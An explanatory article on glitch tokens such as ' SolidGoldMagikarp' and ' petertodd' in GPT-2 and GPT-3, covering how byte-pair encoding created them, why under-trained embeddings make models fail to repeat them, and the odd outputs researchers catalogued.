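# SolidGoldMagikarp and glitch tokens in language models

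## How the strings were found in January and February 2023

A glitch token is an entry in a language model's vocabulary that makes the model behave abnormally, most often by failing to repeat the entry. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which began as the name of a Reddit user. When asked to repeat that string in early 2023, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT replied "distribute", and it gave the same reply when asked again. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) published the finding on the forum LessWrong on 5 February, in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, along with more than a hundred other strings that caused similar failures in OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. They called the tokens "anomalous" or "weird". In their third post, *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, they dated the find to mid-January and noted that people online had already begun to say "glitch tokens", which became the usual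 name.

### Tokens and embeddings

Before language models like these process text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single symbols. The model handles each token as one numbered unit and does not read its letters. The tokenizer usually attaches a space to the word after it, so " dog" and "dog" are different tokens. Many glitch tokens also begin with a space, which is shown inside the quotation marks.

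A model's vocabulary is the list of all the tokens it can read or write. Developers fix this list before training, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 share one with 50,257 entries. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is number 43453 in that list. When the string appears in a prompt, the model receives that number instead of the letters.

Each token also has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model. The smallest GPT-2 model uses 768 numbers per token. Training adjusts these numbers, and tokens with related meanings tend to end up with similar lists. Researchers can treat each list as the coordinates of a point and measure distances between the 50,257 points in the vocabulary.

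The model generates text one token at a time, scoring every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time.

### How odd strings get into a vocabulary

Developers usually build a language model's vocabulary with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began as a way to compress text. BPE starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a body of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers want. This process can add a token such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" without anyone at OpenAI choosing it by hand.

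Hugging Face's *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization*, a lesson in the company's online course, works through a small example. The text contains "hug" 10 times, "pug" 5 times, "pun" 12 times, "bun" 4 times and "hugs" 5 times. Each word starts as a sequence of single letters. The pair "u" and "g" occurs 20 times across "hug", "pug" and "hugs", more than "u" and "n" with 16 or "h" and "u" with 15, so "ug" becomes the first new token. The pairs are then recounted, and the next merges produce "un" and then "hug", from "h" and "ug". The lesson stops there, but the same rule gives three more merges, the last two of them tied at 5.

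| New token | Occurrences when created | Occurrences after all six merges |
|---|---|---|
| ug | 20 | 0 |
| un | 16 | 4 |
| hug | 15 | 10 |
| pun | 12 | 12 |
| pug | 5 | 5 |
| hugs | 5 | 5 |

Strings get their own tokens based only on how often they appear in the text, whether they are English words or usernames. The pair in the first row, "ug", was the most common in the whole text. By the end, every word that contained it has a longer token, so "ug" never appears by itself, but it stays in the vocabulary.

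Standard BPE keeps every token it creates, so the final list consists of the 256 possible bytes, any special markers, and all the merges (*Pruned BPE*, 2026). GPT-2 has one special marker and exactly 50,000 merges. Leftover fragments are common, such as "entucky", which is redundant once "Kentucky" exists (*BPE Gets Picky*, 2024). In *LiteToken* (2026), Sun, Yang and colleagues found that fragments of this kind, such as " includ", made up about 4 to 10 percent of the Latin-script entries in six widely used tokenizers.

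BPE numbers tokens in the order it creates them, so GPT-2's token list shows how some long tokens were built from shorter ones. "reportprint" is number 30897, "embedreportprint" is 30898 and "cloneembedreportprint" is 30899. "rawdownload" is 30905, and 30906 joins it to "cloneembedreportprint" to make the 32-character "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint". All five are glitch tokens. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, a LessWrong post from September 2024, suggests that when the numbers are this close, the shorter piece hardly ever occurred outside the longer one. The gap is wider between "GoldMagikarp", at 42202, and " SolidGoldMagikarp", at 43453. The post also examines " practition", which has its own token even though " practitioner" and " practitioners" do too. In OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, the fragment appeared on its own only 13 times, mostly in misspellings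 and words broken across lines.

### From clusters to strange strings

Rumbelow and Watkins came across these tokens while developing a method they called prompt generation at SERI-MATS, a research programme in AI safety. The method searches for the input that makes a model most likely to produce a chosen output. Researchers already did this with image classifiers by starting from random pixels and adjusting them little by little. Tokens cannot be adjusted gradually, so the pair adjusted embeddings instead, while keeping them close to the embeddings of real tokens.

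The search depends on related tokens lying near one another. The researchers established this with k-means clustering, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of groups. It assigns each point to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Many of the groups were recognisable collections of related words. The researchers looked up the token nearest each group's centre to see what the group was about.

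They expected a typical member of the group, but repeatedly got the same few tokens that didn't fit: control characters, " TheNitromeFan", " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint". The token nearest a group's centre seldom belonged to that group.

They first guessed, wrongly, that these tokens had the smallest norms, meaning that their embeddings lay closest to the zero point of the space. They then tried the centroid, the average position of all 50,257 embeddings, and found that many of the odd tokens were among the closest to it. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023), which followed a day after the first post, gives distances for GPT-J, an open model that uses the same vocabulary plus some padding. In that model, " SolidGoldMagikarp" lies about 0.063 from the centroid, roughly a sixteenth of the mean distance for all tokens, which is about 1.003.

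This partly explains the clustering results. In hundreds of dimensions, the members of a group can lie far from their own centre in different directions, while a token near the middle of the whole cloud is fairly close to every centre. A reader told Rumbelow and Watkins that this effect is called hubness. As the number of dimensions grows, a few points become near neighbours of many others.

Closeness to the centroid is a poor general test for glitch tokens. It worked in GPT-J and, less dramatically, in the smallest GPT-2, where the closest tokens lay about 1.53 from the centroid against a mean of 3.39. Even there, four of the twenty tokens farthest from the centroid, among them "soDeliveryDate" and "natureconservancy", are on the researchers' own list of glitch tokens. In GPT2-xl, the largest GPT-2, the pattern reversed. The odd tokens were at the outer edge, around 3.3 from the centroid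 against a mean of 1.84, and the closest tokens were everyday ones such as " It" and " That". If Rumbelow and Watkins had started with GPT2-xl, they might have found nothing unusual near the centroid.

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins searched Google for the origin of the strings and found nothing of substance. They then asked ChatGPT, which treated "SolidGoldMagikarp" as if it were the word "distribute".

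### Screening all 50,257 tokens

ChatGPT was poorly suited to systematic testing because it offered no control over temperature and OpenAI kept changing it. The researchers moved to davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, and set the temperature to 0. They wrote twelve slight variations on the prompt "Please can you repeat back the string", followed by the token in quotation marks.

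They then made requests of this kind for every token in the vocabulary. A pattern-matching program compared each answer with the original string, ignoring differences such as capital letters and quotation marks, and ruled out all but a few thousand tokens. The researchers grouped the remaining tokens into lists of 50 and asked ChatGPT to repeat each list as accurately as it could, which left 374 tokens.

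They sorted the remainder by how badly the models went wrong, and labelled 133 of the tokens "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused". The "merely confused" tokens are mostly word endings that rarely stand alone. ChatGPT answered "website" when asked for "bsite" and "physics" when asked for "ysics". It could write these fragments in other circumstances, but tended to complete the word when asked for the fragment alone.

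The boundary between the two sets is not sharp, and Rumbelow and Watkins called their working definition "somewhat fuzzy". The first list soon grew to 141 as they and others noticed further cases. Two of the additions, "aterasu" and " Leilan", also appear in the published list of merely confused tokens. Counts such as 133 or 141 are therefore best taken as the result of one search with one kind of prompt. The first step of that search would have excluded any token that the model happened to repeat correctly.

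Two checks suggest that the strings didn't cause trouble simply because they look odd. One used GPT-2 and GPT-J. These models had no training in following instructions, so the researchers showed them three strings correctly repeated and then a fourth to copy. They did this with 85 glitch tokens, 100 random English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits.

| Model | Glitch tokens repeated (of 85) | English words (of 100) | Nonsense strings (of 100) |
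|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 18 (21%) | 82 | 89 |
| GPT2-xl | 43 (51%) | 98 | 94 |
| GPT-J | 17 (20%) | 100 | 100 |

GPT-J copied every nonsense string but only a fifth of the glitch tokens. The tokenizer splits a nonsense string into several short, common tokens that the model can copy one at a time, whereas " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a single token.

Vice's technology desk also tested the strings for its article *ChatGPT Can Be Broken by Entering These Strange Words*. ChatGPT repeated "TheNitroFan" correctly but turned "TheNitromeFan" into "182", even without the leading space. Asked who TheNitromeFan was, it answered that 182 is a number, not a person. Watkins told Vice that an earlier GPT-3 model would have repeated "streamer dot" or "streamer clot" perfectly but responded abnormally to "StreamerBot".

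### What the models wrote instead

ChatGPT usually stalled on a glitch token, often straight after the opening quotation mark. In a few cases it reliably gave an unrelated word instead. " guiActiveUn" became " reception", and " Smartstocks" became "Followers", then "406" a couple of weeks later, and after that nothing. With the longer strings, it sometimes copied the beginning and stopped where the string contained another glitch token.

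Most of the answers that made the discovery famous came from davinci-instruct-beta. Many were evasions like "I can't hear you", "I don't understand", or text resembling an error page, such as "You are not authorized to access this information." At other times the model substituted another word, giving "dog" for " DevOnline" and "idiosyncrasy" for " guiIcon". Some substitutes resembled the original in sound or subject, as with "Institute" for "InstoreAndOnline" and "Dragons" for " Skydragon".

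Sometimes the model replaced one glitch token with another. When asked for "EStreamFrame", it could produce "SpaceEngineers", a string it failed to produce when asked for it directly. The researchers recorded every such case among the first 80 or so tokens and drew them as a network. One chain ran from "龍喚士", Japanese for "dragon caller", to " Dragonbound". All twelve prompts asking for " Dragonbound" produced the single word "Deity", which was not one of the glitch tokens.

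The model answered some strings with insults. It replied "You're a jerk" to "StreamerBot" and something cruder to "?????-?????-", a string whose origin the researchers never traced. Other replies sounded ominous, such as "They're not going to be happy about this" for " externalTo". The replies to " petertodd" were dark enough that Watkins later studied that token separately.

The model would also spell out a different word, or letters that formed no word, in place of the string. It spelled " strutConnector" as "C-A-T-E-R-P-O-O-L" and "SpaceEngineers" as "S-I-N-G-U-R-I-D". It also gave wrong pronunciations, such as "noun" for "oreAndOnline".

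The string " newcom" kept appearing whatever the prompt. The researchers estimated that it was in about 15 percent of the many thousands of answers they collected, sometimes as a sort of pun ("You are a newcommer"). It is not a glitch token, and the models repeated it without difficulty. The strings "slaught", "senal" and "volunte" also recurred, though much less often. All four look like BPE leftovers, from "newcomer", "slaughter", "arsenal" and "volunteer". Rumbelow and Watkins could not explain why davinci-instruct-beta fell back on them. GPT-2 and GPT-J showed no sign of doing so, and OpenAI had not released the GPT-3 embeddings, which might have helped to explain it.

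The answers also varied at temperature 0, where the same prompt should always produce the same output. The researchers first noticed this when they reran the "StreamerBot" prompt and often got an evasion instead of the insult. For " guiActiveUn", the model answered "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often. The researchers tentatively attributed the variation to rounding errors in the computation.

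GPT-2 and GPT-J gave blander replies to the same requests. These were mostly apologies, though GPT2-xl occasionally made proclamations such as "I am the one who is the most powerful in the world". These outputs are weaker evidence of an effect specific to the tokens, because neither model could be expected to follow the instruction anyway.

The published examples are also a selection. The researchers tested 133 tokens with twelve prompt wordings, often several times, and apart from the figure for " newcom" they did not estimate how common each kind of answer was. They released their results for the first 73 tokens so that others could reproduce them. The examples show that an instruction-trained model could answer a harmless request with an insult, but it is much less clear how often it did so.

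On 14 February 2023, nine days after the first post, Rumbelow and Watkins added a note at the top saying that OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT. Watkins had told Vice that a patch would not fix the underlying problem, and OpenAI had not answered Vice's request for comment. The older GPT-3 models still gave strange answers in OpenAI's playground, a web page where users could try them directly, and davinci-instruct-beta gave the strangest.

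## Why the models failed on these strings

### Where the strings came from

SolidGoldMagikarp and TheNitromeFan were users of r/counting, a section of Reddit whose members count upwards together, one number per post. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* traces six of the strings to the group's "Hall of Counters", a chart of its most prolific posters. The software developer Simon Willison reports in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that davidjl123, the top-ranked user, made 163,477 posts. Byte-pair encoding merges character sequences that occur frequently, as a username attached to that many posts does.

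Other strings came from software. The researchers found "quickShip" and "inventoryQuantity" in the page code of an online shop's listing for an ivory dress. Ten tokens came from Kerbal Space Program, a game about building rockets. "ForgeModLoader" occurs in Minecraft logs, and "PsyNetMessage" in logs from Rocket League, a football game played with cars. " Leilan" and " Skydragon" are characters in the Japanese mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. Three more tokens are pieces of a Japanese rendering of "thirty-one", which a reader linked to a promotion in the same game for the ice-cream chain Baskin-Robbins.

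A LessWrong user called Lao Mein later searched OpenWebText, the public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, for the remaining strings. The resulting post, *Glitch token catalog*, quotes a page that shows where "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint" came from. The text-sharing site Pastebin had a row of buttons labelled raw, download, clone, embed, report and print, and whatever program copied the page ran the labels together. Lao Mein found a source for everything on the list except "?????-?????-" and its first half, "?????-". The shorter string occurred three times, where question marks had replaced the letters of a tweet in Hindi.

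Most of this is repetitive text that a developer might well leave out of training. The first LessWrong post suggested, as a "possible, partial explanation", that OpenAI built the vocabulary from raw web text but trained the models on a more selective collection, so a string could be common enough to get its own token and then hardly ever appear in training. For GPT-2 this is an inference. One reader objected that OpenAI's paper on the model mentions no separate text for the tokenizer, and that developers would normally build a tokenizer from the training text. The case for the explanation therefore depends on what such a mismatch would do to a model, and on comparisons between models whose training text is public.

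### What training does to an absent token

During training, a model predicts each next token in a text, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's numbers so that the correct token becomes more probable. The algorithm calculates a gradient for each number, which measures how the prediction error would change if that number changed slightly. It then moves each number a small step in the direction that reduces the error. A setting called the learning rate controls the size of the step.

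An embedding affects the model's predictions only when its token is in the text. If " SolidGoldMagikarp" never appears in the training text, the gradient for its embedding is always zero, so the embedding keeps the random values it started with.

Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every number slightly at each step to stop the numbers from growing too large. Suppose the learning rate is 0.0003 and the decay setting is 0.1. Each step then removes 0.0003 × 0.1 = 0.00003 of a number's value. After 100,000 steps with no gradient, (1 − 0.00003)^100,000, or about 5 percent, of the original value remains. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, which slows the shrinkage, and some exempt embeddings from decay. In every case, the model ends up with a list of numbers that carries no information about the string.

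The output embedding, which the model uses to score a token as the next one to write, has a different history. Call the output embedding u, and let h be the list of numbers the model has computed from the text so far. The token's score is the dot product u · h, meaning that matching entries are multiplied and the results added up. The model converts the scores of all tokens into probabilities. For the usual measure of error, the gradient for u is

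(p − y)h

where p is the probability the model gave the token, and y is 1 if the token really came next and 0 if it did not. The training step moves u against this gradient.

At the start of training, every token in GPT-2's vocabulary has a probability of roughly 1/50,257, or 0.00002. The token that came next in the text has a gradient of about −0.99998h, where h is the model's final hidden state, so its output embedding moves strongly towards h. Every other token has a gradient of about 0.00002h and moves very slightly away. A token that never appears gets only this small push away, at every position in the training text. The pushes fade as its probability approaches zero, by which time the model scores the token very low in any context.

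A glitch token can therefore fail both as input and as output. In a prompt, it gives the model numbers that training never made meaningful, and the model scores it low as a next token even when it is the correct one. These failures explain why the model fails to repeat the string when asked, but not which words it produces instead.

A reader's experiment, described in the comments under Rumbelow and Watkins's second post, suggests that some glitch tokens had received a little training. The reader asked text-davinci-003, another GPT-3 model, for words associated with each token. For " gmaxwell", a Bitcoin developer's username, the model listed "Cryptocurrency", "Blockchain" and "Bitcoin". For " SolidGoldMagikarp", it listed "Disperse", "Allocate", "Circulate" and similar words, which fit ChatGPT's answer "distribute" but are unrelated to Reddit or counting.

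### Tied embeddings and the centroid

GPT-2 uses tied embeddings, so the same list of numbers serves as both a token's input embedding and its output embedding. Updates from the output side therefore also change what the model receives as input. This moves absent tokens from where they started, and since each step pushes all of them away from the same h, they tend to move together. In tied models generally, the shared list ends up closer to a separately trained output embedding than to a separately trained input embedding, because the output gradients are stronger early in training.

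The two lists are separate in GPT-J, as a reader pointed out under the second post. This helps explain the distances from the centroid, the average position of all the embeddings. For each model, the table uses the twenty or so most extreme tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins published, from the end of the range where glitch tokens were common.

| Model | Embeddings | End of the range | Distance from centroid | Mean for all tokens |
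|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | tied | nearest | 1.531 to 1.537 | 3.391 |
| GPT2-xl | tied | farthest | 3.321 to 3.340 | 1.838 |
| GPT-J | separate | nearest | 0.062 to 0.064 | 1.003 |

These bands are narrow. In GPT2-small, the nearest tokens differ by less than 0.01 in their distance from the centroid, while the twenty farthest differ by almost 0.6. The other two models show the same contrast between the end with the glitch tokens and the opposite end, though it is milder in GPT2-xl. Tokens that share a training history, or that were never trained, would be expected to end up at similar distances.

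In GPT-J, ordinary embeddings moved from their starting points in many directions, so their movements largely cancel out in the average embedding, or centroid. Embeddings that stayed small would remain near the centroid. In the two GPT-2 models, the output updates moved the absent tokens into a region of their own. That region is inside the cloud of ordinary tokens in GPT2-small and at its edge in GPT2-xl, where the ordinary tokens also lie closer to the centroid.

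Tying explains why the tokens would gather, but not where. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the models might have begun with different values, and said the next step was to examine copies of the models saved at different stages of training. Not all glitch tokens belong to the group. In GPT2-small, " gmaxwell" is 3.26 from the centroid, which is close to the average.

Tying may also explain why GPT2-xl repeated about half of the glitch tokens in the copying test, while GPT-J, a much larger model, repeated only a fifth. The reader who pointed out the difference in embeddings thought that separate lists would make rare tokens harder to repeat. A tied model uses the same numbers to represent a token in the input and to score it as a possible output, so a general tendency to pass the input through can work even for an unfamiliar token. In GPT-J, the two lists are unrelated until training connects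 them.

GPT2-small also uses the same embeddings for input and output, but it did hardly better than GPT-J. It was the weakest of the three models at copying ordinary words. Some of its embeddings also have a larger dot product with another token's embedding than with themselves, so a straightforward copy would produce the wrong token. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed instead that closeness to the centroid itself hindered repetition. Three models are too few to decide between these explanations.

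It is also uncertain how much of this applies to GPT-3, which gave the most famous answers. One commenter on the first post believed that OpenAI had trained GPT-3 with separate embeddings, in which case the clusters found in GPT-2 might not exist in GPT-3. OpenAI had not released the numbers needed to check this.

### A test across many models

In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) used this explanation to develop a method for finding under-trained tokens, the vocabulary entries that appeared rarely or never in a model's training text. If training leaves a recognisable pattern in the embeddings of absent tokens, a researcher with access to those embeddings can search for the pattern without seeing the training data.

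Because of this mechanism, a model's embeddings can help identify likely glitch tokens. Most vocabularies contain some entries known to be unused, such as padding. Tokens absent from the training data end up with similar output embeddings, so a token whose output embedding resembles those of the unused entries may be a glitch token. If the model has separate input and output embeddings and its developers used weight decay, an unusually small input embedding is another sign.

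Land and Bartolo then tested about the most suspicious 2 percent of each vocabulary by prompting the model to repeat each token. They counted a token as confirmed only if the model gave it a probability below 1 percent. This standard is strict, because a model that gives the right token a probability of 5 percent will usually write something else, but the token would not be confirmed.

The most direct check used OLMo, a language model developed by the Allen Institute for AI, which had published the model's training text. Land and Bartolo counted how often each token occurred in that text, and the indicators matched the counts closely. This is much better evidence than the early posts could offer, because it compares the embeddings with the text the model was trained on.

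Comparing models that share a tokenizer is also informative, because the vocabulary stays the same while the training text changes.

| Tokenizer | Model | Training text | Tokens confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX | the Pile | 10 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo | Dolma | 178 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | WebText | 67 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J | the Pile | 200 |

The research group EleutherAI built the GPT-NeoX tokenizer from the Pile, a large public text collection, and trained GPT-NeoX on the same collection. Only 10 of the 993 tokens tested in that model failed. OLMo uses almost the same vocabulary but was trained on a different collection, Dolma, and 178 failed. Both models have separate input and output embeddings, so tying the two can't explain the gap. Because the vocabularies are so similar, the gap also suggests that a strange-looking string isn't enough to cause a failure.

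Comparing GPT-2 XL with GPT-J supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. GPT-2 XL had 67 confirmed glitch tokens out of 999 tested, while GPT-J, which was trained on text that OpenAI had not used to build the vocabulary, had 200. The models also differ in whether their embeddings are tied, which could affect how well they copy rare tokens, so the training text may not explain the whole difference.

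" SolidGoldMagikarp" was among the confirmed tokens in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, even though Lao Mein found no occurrence of it in OpenWebText. A token absent from the training data can still pass a repetition test, especially in a model with tied embeddings, and GPT2-xl had already copied half of the glitch tokens it was shown. Whether a token is under-trained therefore doesn't always determine whether a model glitches on it.

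### Rare fragments and common glitch tokens

A token can also be under-trained when the tokenizer and the model are trained on the same text, as with the leftover fragment " practition". In OpenWebText, " practitioner" occurs 9,942 times and " practitioners" 14,646 times, but the fragment itself occurs only 13 times.

One of the 13 is the misspelling " practitionerr", which the tokenizer splits into " practition" and "err" rather than " practitioner" and "r". The tokenizer applies merges in the order it learned them, and the merge that makes "err" comes long before the one that makes " practitioner".

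*A New Class of Glitch Tokens* reports a few similar cases. "ortunately", with 14 occurrences, also behaved like a glitch token in GPT-2, while " volunte", with 34, did not. This fits the idea that a model may need only a few dozen examples to learn to handle a token, though these cases are too few to establish a threshold.

Lao Mein also doubted that OpenAI had excluded most of the glitch strings from training. In OpenWebText, " petertodd" occurs 29 times and "ertodd" 125 times. The longest token made of repeated "ÃÂ", a pair of garbled characters, occurs 9,468 times, all on archive.org. OpenWebText is a reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, so these counts may not match the original. If they are roughly right, total exclusion does not explain these tokens. Rarity would still explain " petertodd", but not a token that occurs thousands of times.

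The token ".[" is the hardest to explain by rarity. The *Glitch token catalog* classifies it as a glitch token, even though it appears in 20,604 of OpenWebText's 20,610 files. Lao Mein argues that frequency matters less than whether a token helps to predict what follows. If it seldom does, the model learns in training to ignore it. When a user then asks "What is X?" about such a token, the model may answer as if X were missing.

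Lao Mein put a long run of "ÃÂ" into the middle of the phrase " Paris is the capital of". GPT-2 continued with a country, as it would have without the interruption, although one of the two continuations placed Paris in "the world's largest and most populous Arab country". Another LessWrong user had noticed something similar before the patch, when ChatGPT was asked to repeat "2+5=ertodd" and wrote "2+5=7".

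A few examples of this kind are suggestive at best. The idea is still useful for common tokens, which had plenty of training, so their failures need another explanation. It explains less well why so many glitch tokens are rare, and Lao Mein's own counts show that most of the documented ones are. The model can't have learned to ignore a token that never appeared in training, so it would have to ignore unfamiliar tokens by default. Lao Mein thinks it does, but the post doesn't test this separately.

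### Hubness and rounding errors

Hubness, in which a few points are near neighbours of very many others, explains part of the discovery, though some readers thought it explained all of it. Rumbelow and Watkins found many glitch tokens among the nearest neighbours of " newcom", the word fragment that kept turning up in GPT-3's answers. They at first thought this significant, but then found similar neighbours for almost any token they tried.

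Lack of training is the better explanation for the failures, because hubness can't account for them. The glitch tokens had turned up beside every cluster because of their central position, but in GPT2-xl many of them lie at the outer edge, and the model still failed to copy about half of those it was tested on.

Rounding probably explains why answers varied at temperature 0. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. The order may depend on how the hardware divides up the work. This usually doesn't affect the answer, because the top-scoring token is well ahead of the others. But if two tokens are almost level, a tiny change can alter which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different token.

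The first post suggested that glitch tokens make such near-ties more common because they give the model so little information to work with. The two answers to " guiActiveUn", "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana", fit this well, as they differ only after the first two words. But one user of OpenAI's models reported the variation on ordinary prompts too, with the probabilities of leading tokens shifting by about 1 percent between identical requests. Nobody outside OpenAI could inspect the computation, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

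## The " petertodd" study and the lessons people drew

The glitch token " petertodd" is a Bitcoin developer's username. GPT-3 responded to it with such dark answers that Watkins kept returning to it for almost two years. The answers have no bearing on the developer himself, as Watkins made clear at the start of his main study.

He noticed the effect in January 2023, while testing davinci-instruct-beta at temperature 0. Small changes in wording often changed the model's answer completely, so he tried adding "immediately!" to his usual prompt, "Please repeat the string ' petertodd' back to me". The model spelled out "Nothing is fair in this world of madness!" in capitals, with hyphens between the letters. The same prompt produced nothing remarkable with the other glitch tokens.

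On 15 April, Watkins published *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon* (2023), a long catalogue of what three versions of GPT-3 wrote about the token. The three were davinci-instruct-beta; the base model, davinci, which had learned only to continue text; and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had made more polite by training it further on people's judgements of its answers. For most prompts Watkins collected 250 answers at temperature 0.7, and he released the data. He called the study an initial report of unexplained findings. His only claim about causes was that machine-learning theory might explain why the token produced erratic behaviour, but not why it produced this kind.

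### Villain or hero

When Watkins asked davinci-instruct-beta "So what's the deal with ' petertodd'?", it often answered as if he had asked about a tyrant, an antagonist or neoliberalism. Most of the poems it wrote about ' petertodd' focused on rage, decay or the end of the world, though a minority were affectionate and some were about cryptocurrency. Of 250 stories that began "This is the tale of petertodd and", almost 20 percent involved a quest to rule or destroy the world or the universe.

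To get answers he could count, Watkins asked the same model which character from a given work or tradition was most closely related to " petertodd". For some of these questions, the table gives the two most frequent answers out of 250.

| Characters from | Most frequent | Second |
|---|---|---|
| *Doctor Who* | The Master (151) | The Doctor (55) |
| *Harry Potter* | Voldemort (89) | Albus Dumbledore (25) |
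| *The Lord of the Rings* | Sauron (78) | Gollum (71) |
| The Bible | Satan (75) | Judas Iscariot (22) |
| Greek mythology | Prometheus (60) | Hades (13) |
| Hindu deities | Shiva (58) | Vishnu (48) |

Villains clearly lead in stories that have an obvious one. The last two rows fit this pattern less well. Prometheus stole fire to help humanity, and the top three Hindu answers (Brahma came next, with 41) are the three gods most likely to appear on any list of Hindu gods. The study gives no comparison figures for these questions, and the table would look much the same if davinci-instruct-beta tended to name a famous villain whenever it couldn't interpret a string. One reader had already noticed that this model gave extreme or emotional answers to glitch tokens far more often than OpenAI's other models did.

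The villain largely disappeared in text-davinci-003, which often matched "petertodd" with figures such as the biblical priest Melchizedek, Shakespeare's Prospero and the android Data from *Star Trek*. At temperature 0, the base model completed "petertodd is the archetype of" with the anti-hero, while text-davinci-003 completed it with the hero. Watkins attributed the change to the later training, which rewarded friendly answers.

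### " Leilan" as the opposite figure

The model text-davinci-003 often didn't write about " petertodd" when asked to. Watkins asked it for a poem about " petertodd" 2,000 times, and only 12 of the poems contained the name. " Leilan", another glitch token, appeared in 1,042 of them, and " Skydragon" in 485. The model would announce a poem about Skydragon and then write one in praise of Leilan.

In the game Puzzle & Dragons, Leilan is a fire dragon in the form of a winged woman with flaming swords. The models instead wrote about a mother goddess or a moon goddess. Watkins had each model complete "Leilan is the archetype of" 500 times. The word "goddess" appeared in 93 percent of the completions from text-davinci-003, 67 percent from davinci-instruct-beta and 43 percent from the base model. Mesopotamia came up in 87 percent of the completions from text-davinci-003, but in only 1 percent from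 davinci-instruct-beta and 6 percent from the base model.

Much of this has an ordinary explanation. Tell Leilan is an archaeological site in Syria, once a Mesopotamian city whose people would have worshipped the goddess Ishtar, and most characters in the game are named after gods. A model trained on a few such uses of the token could well have learned to follow it with mentions of goddesses. " Leilan" would then be an under-trained token with some real associations, like " gmaxwell", which was associated with Bitcoin.

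Watkins also put both names into one prompt, "This is the tale of Leilan and petertodd". In davinci-instruct-beta's stories they were often twin deities of light and dark who had once lived in harmony, while in text-davinci-003's they were often allies. The contrast is hard to interpret because the prompt already suggests a story about two matched figures. Watkins tried a few other pairs but made no systematic comparison. One story, about "reportprint" and " gmaxwell", also opened with two figures who "were once close friends" and Bitcoin collaborators, so the theme of lost harmony may come partly from the prompt. Later retellings left out some of these differences. Religion Watch's *Self-generated spirituality by AI?*, from Baylor University, describes antagonism between the two as a regular feature of ChatGPT, although Watkins had run the paired prompts on the GPT-3 models.

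### Comparisons with other names

The best evidence that " petertodd" had an effect of its own comes from a set of questions to text-davinci-003, which often linked the token with artificial intelligence. Here Watkins did run comparisons, using "petertogg", an invented name, and " gmaxwell", the username of another Bitcoin developer and itself a glitch token. The table shows the approximate share of answers that mentioned AI.

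| Prompt | petertodd | petertogg | gmaxwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tell me something reassuring about ..." | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| "What do you get when you cross ... with language?" | 35% | 4% | 6% |
| "What do you get if you allowed ... to steer human civilisation?" | 60% | 4% | 4% |

The questions alone cannot explain such large differences, and the results for " gmaxwell" show that neither a link to Bitcoin nor being a glitch token is enough to produce them. When asked the last question about " petertodd", the model also mentioned Ultron, the robot villain of Marvel's comics, in almost a quarter of its answers. Ultron never came up for the other two names. The link to AI also appeared with " Leilan". When Watkins asked the same model what kind of technology it associated with that name, 62 percent of the answers mentioned AI.

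The study has no such comparison for cruelty, conquest or despair, the themes that made it famous. The token " gmaxwell" would have been an especially good test of Watkins's later suggestion that hostile comments about Peter Todd in the training data had pushed " petertodd" towards villains. A commenter on the first LessWrong post, who said he was the developer behind " gmaxwell", wrote that he and Todd had both been targets of online harassment. If Watkins is right, " gmaxwell" should have produced dark answers too.

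The results from GPT-2 were more mundane. A reader used an automatic search to find the prompts most likely to make GPT-2 write " petertodd" next. The model then went on to write about blockchains and "proof of work", the computation that secures Bitcoin. Some of the prompts the search found contained " gmaxwell". So in that model, at least, the token still had its original associations.

Watkins got some of the most extreme passages by building prompts from earlier answers. He once asked the base model to complete "If ' petertodd' were an astronomical object, it would be a". One answer described " petertodd" as unwilling to be made to do things and as "a self-modifying loop". He pasted those lines into the prompt and ran it again, and the new answers were reliably malevolent. Because the prompt already described a character, these answers are poor evidence that the character came from the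 token.

### The last days of GPT-3

OpenAI withdrew all its GPT-3 models in early January 2024. In *′ petertodd’’s last stand* (January 2024), Watkins described retrying his old prompts in the final weeks before the withdrawal and finding that davinci-instruct-beta had changed. Early in 2023, asking it to repeat "?????-?????-" had produced the same obscene insult every time. Now the model repeated the string correctly in 97 of 100 runs and produced the insult in the other 3. Watkins acknowledged that he had been wrong to believe GPT-3 was incapable of writing the string. Rob Miles demonstrated the earlier behaviour in a video for the YouTube channel Computerphile.

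The "world of madness" sentence had changed as well, and Watkins could see where because OpenAI's interface showed the five highest-scoring candidates for each token. After the letters of "Nothing is fair", "E" and "I" were almost equally likely, with about 27 and 26 percent of the probability shared by those five candidates. "I" led to "in this world", while "E" led to a loop of near-nonsense. To get from "in this world" to "madness", Watkins had to choose a third-placed "D" over "K" and "N". The sentence had struck people in the room as a proclamation, but it was one of several that the model was about equally likely to spell.

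He also came to doubt that OpenAI had patched ChatGPT in February 2023. He thought it more likely that the company had replaced the model with one with a different vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. The new tokenizer would split " petertodd" into several familiar pieces, so the glitch would disappear without anyone trying to fix it.

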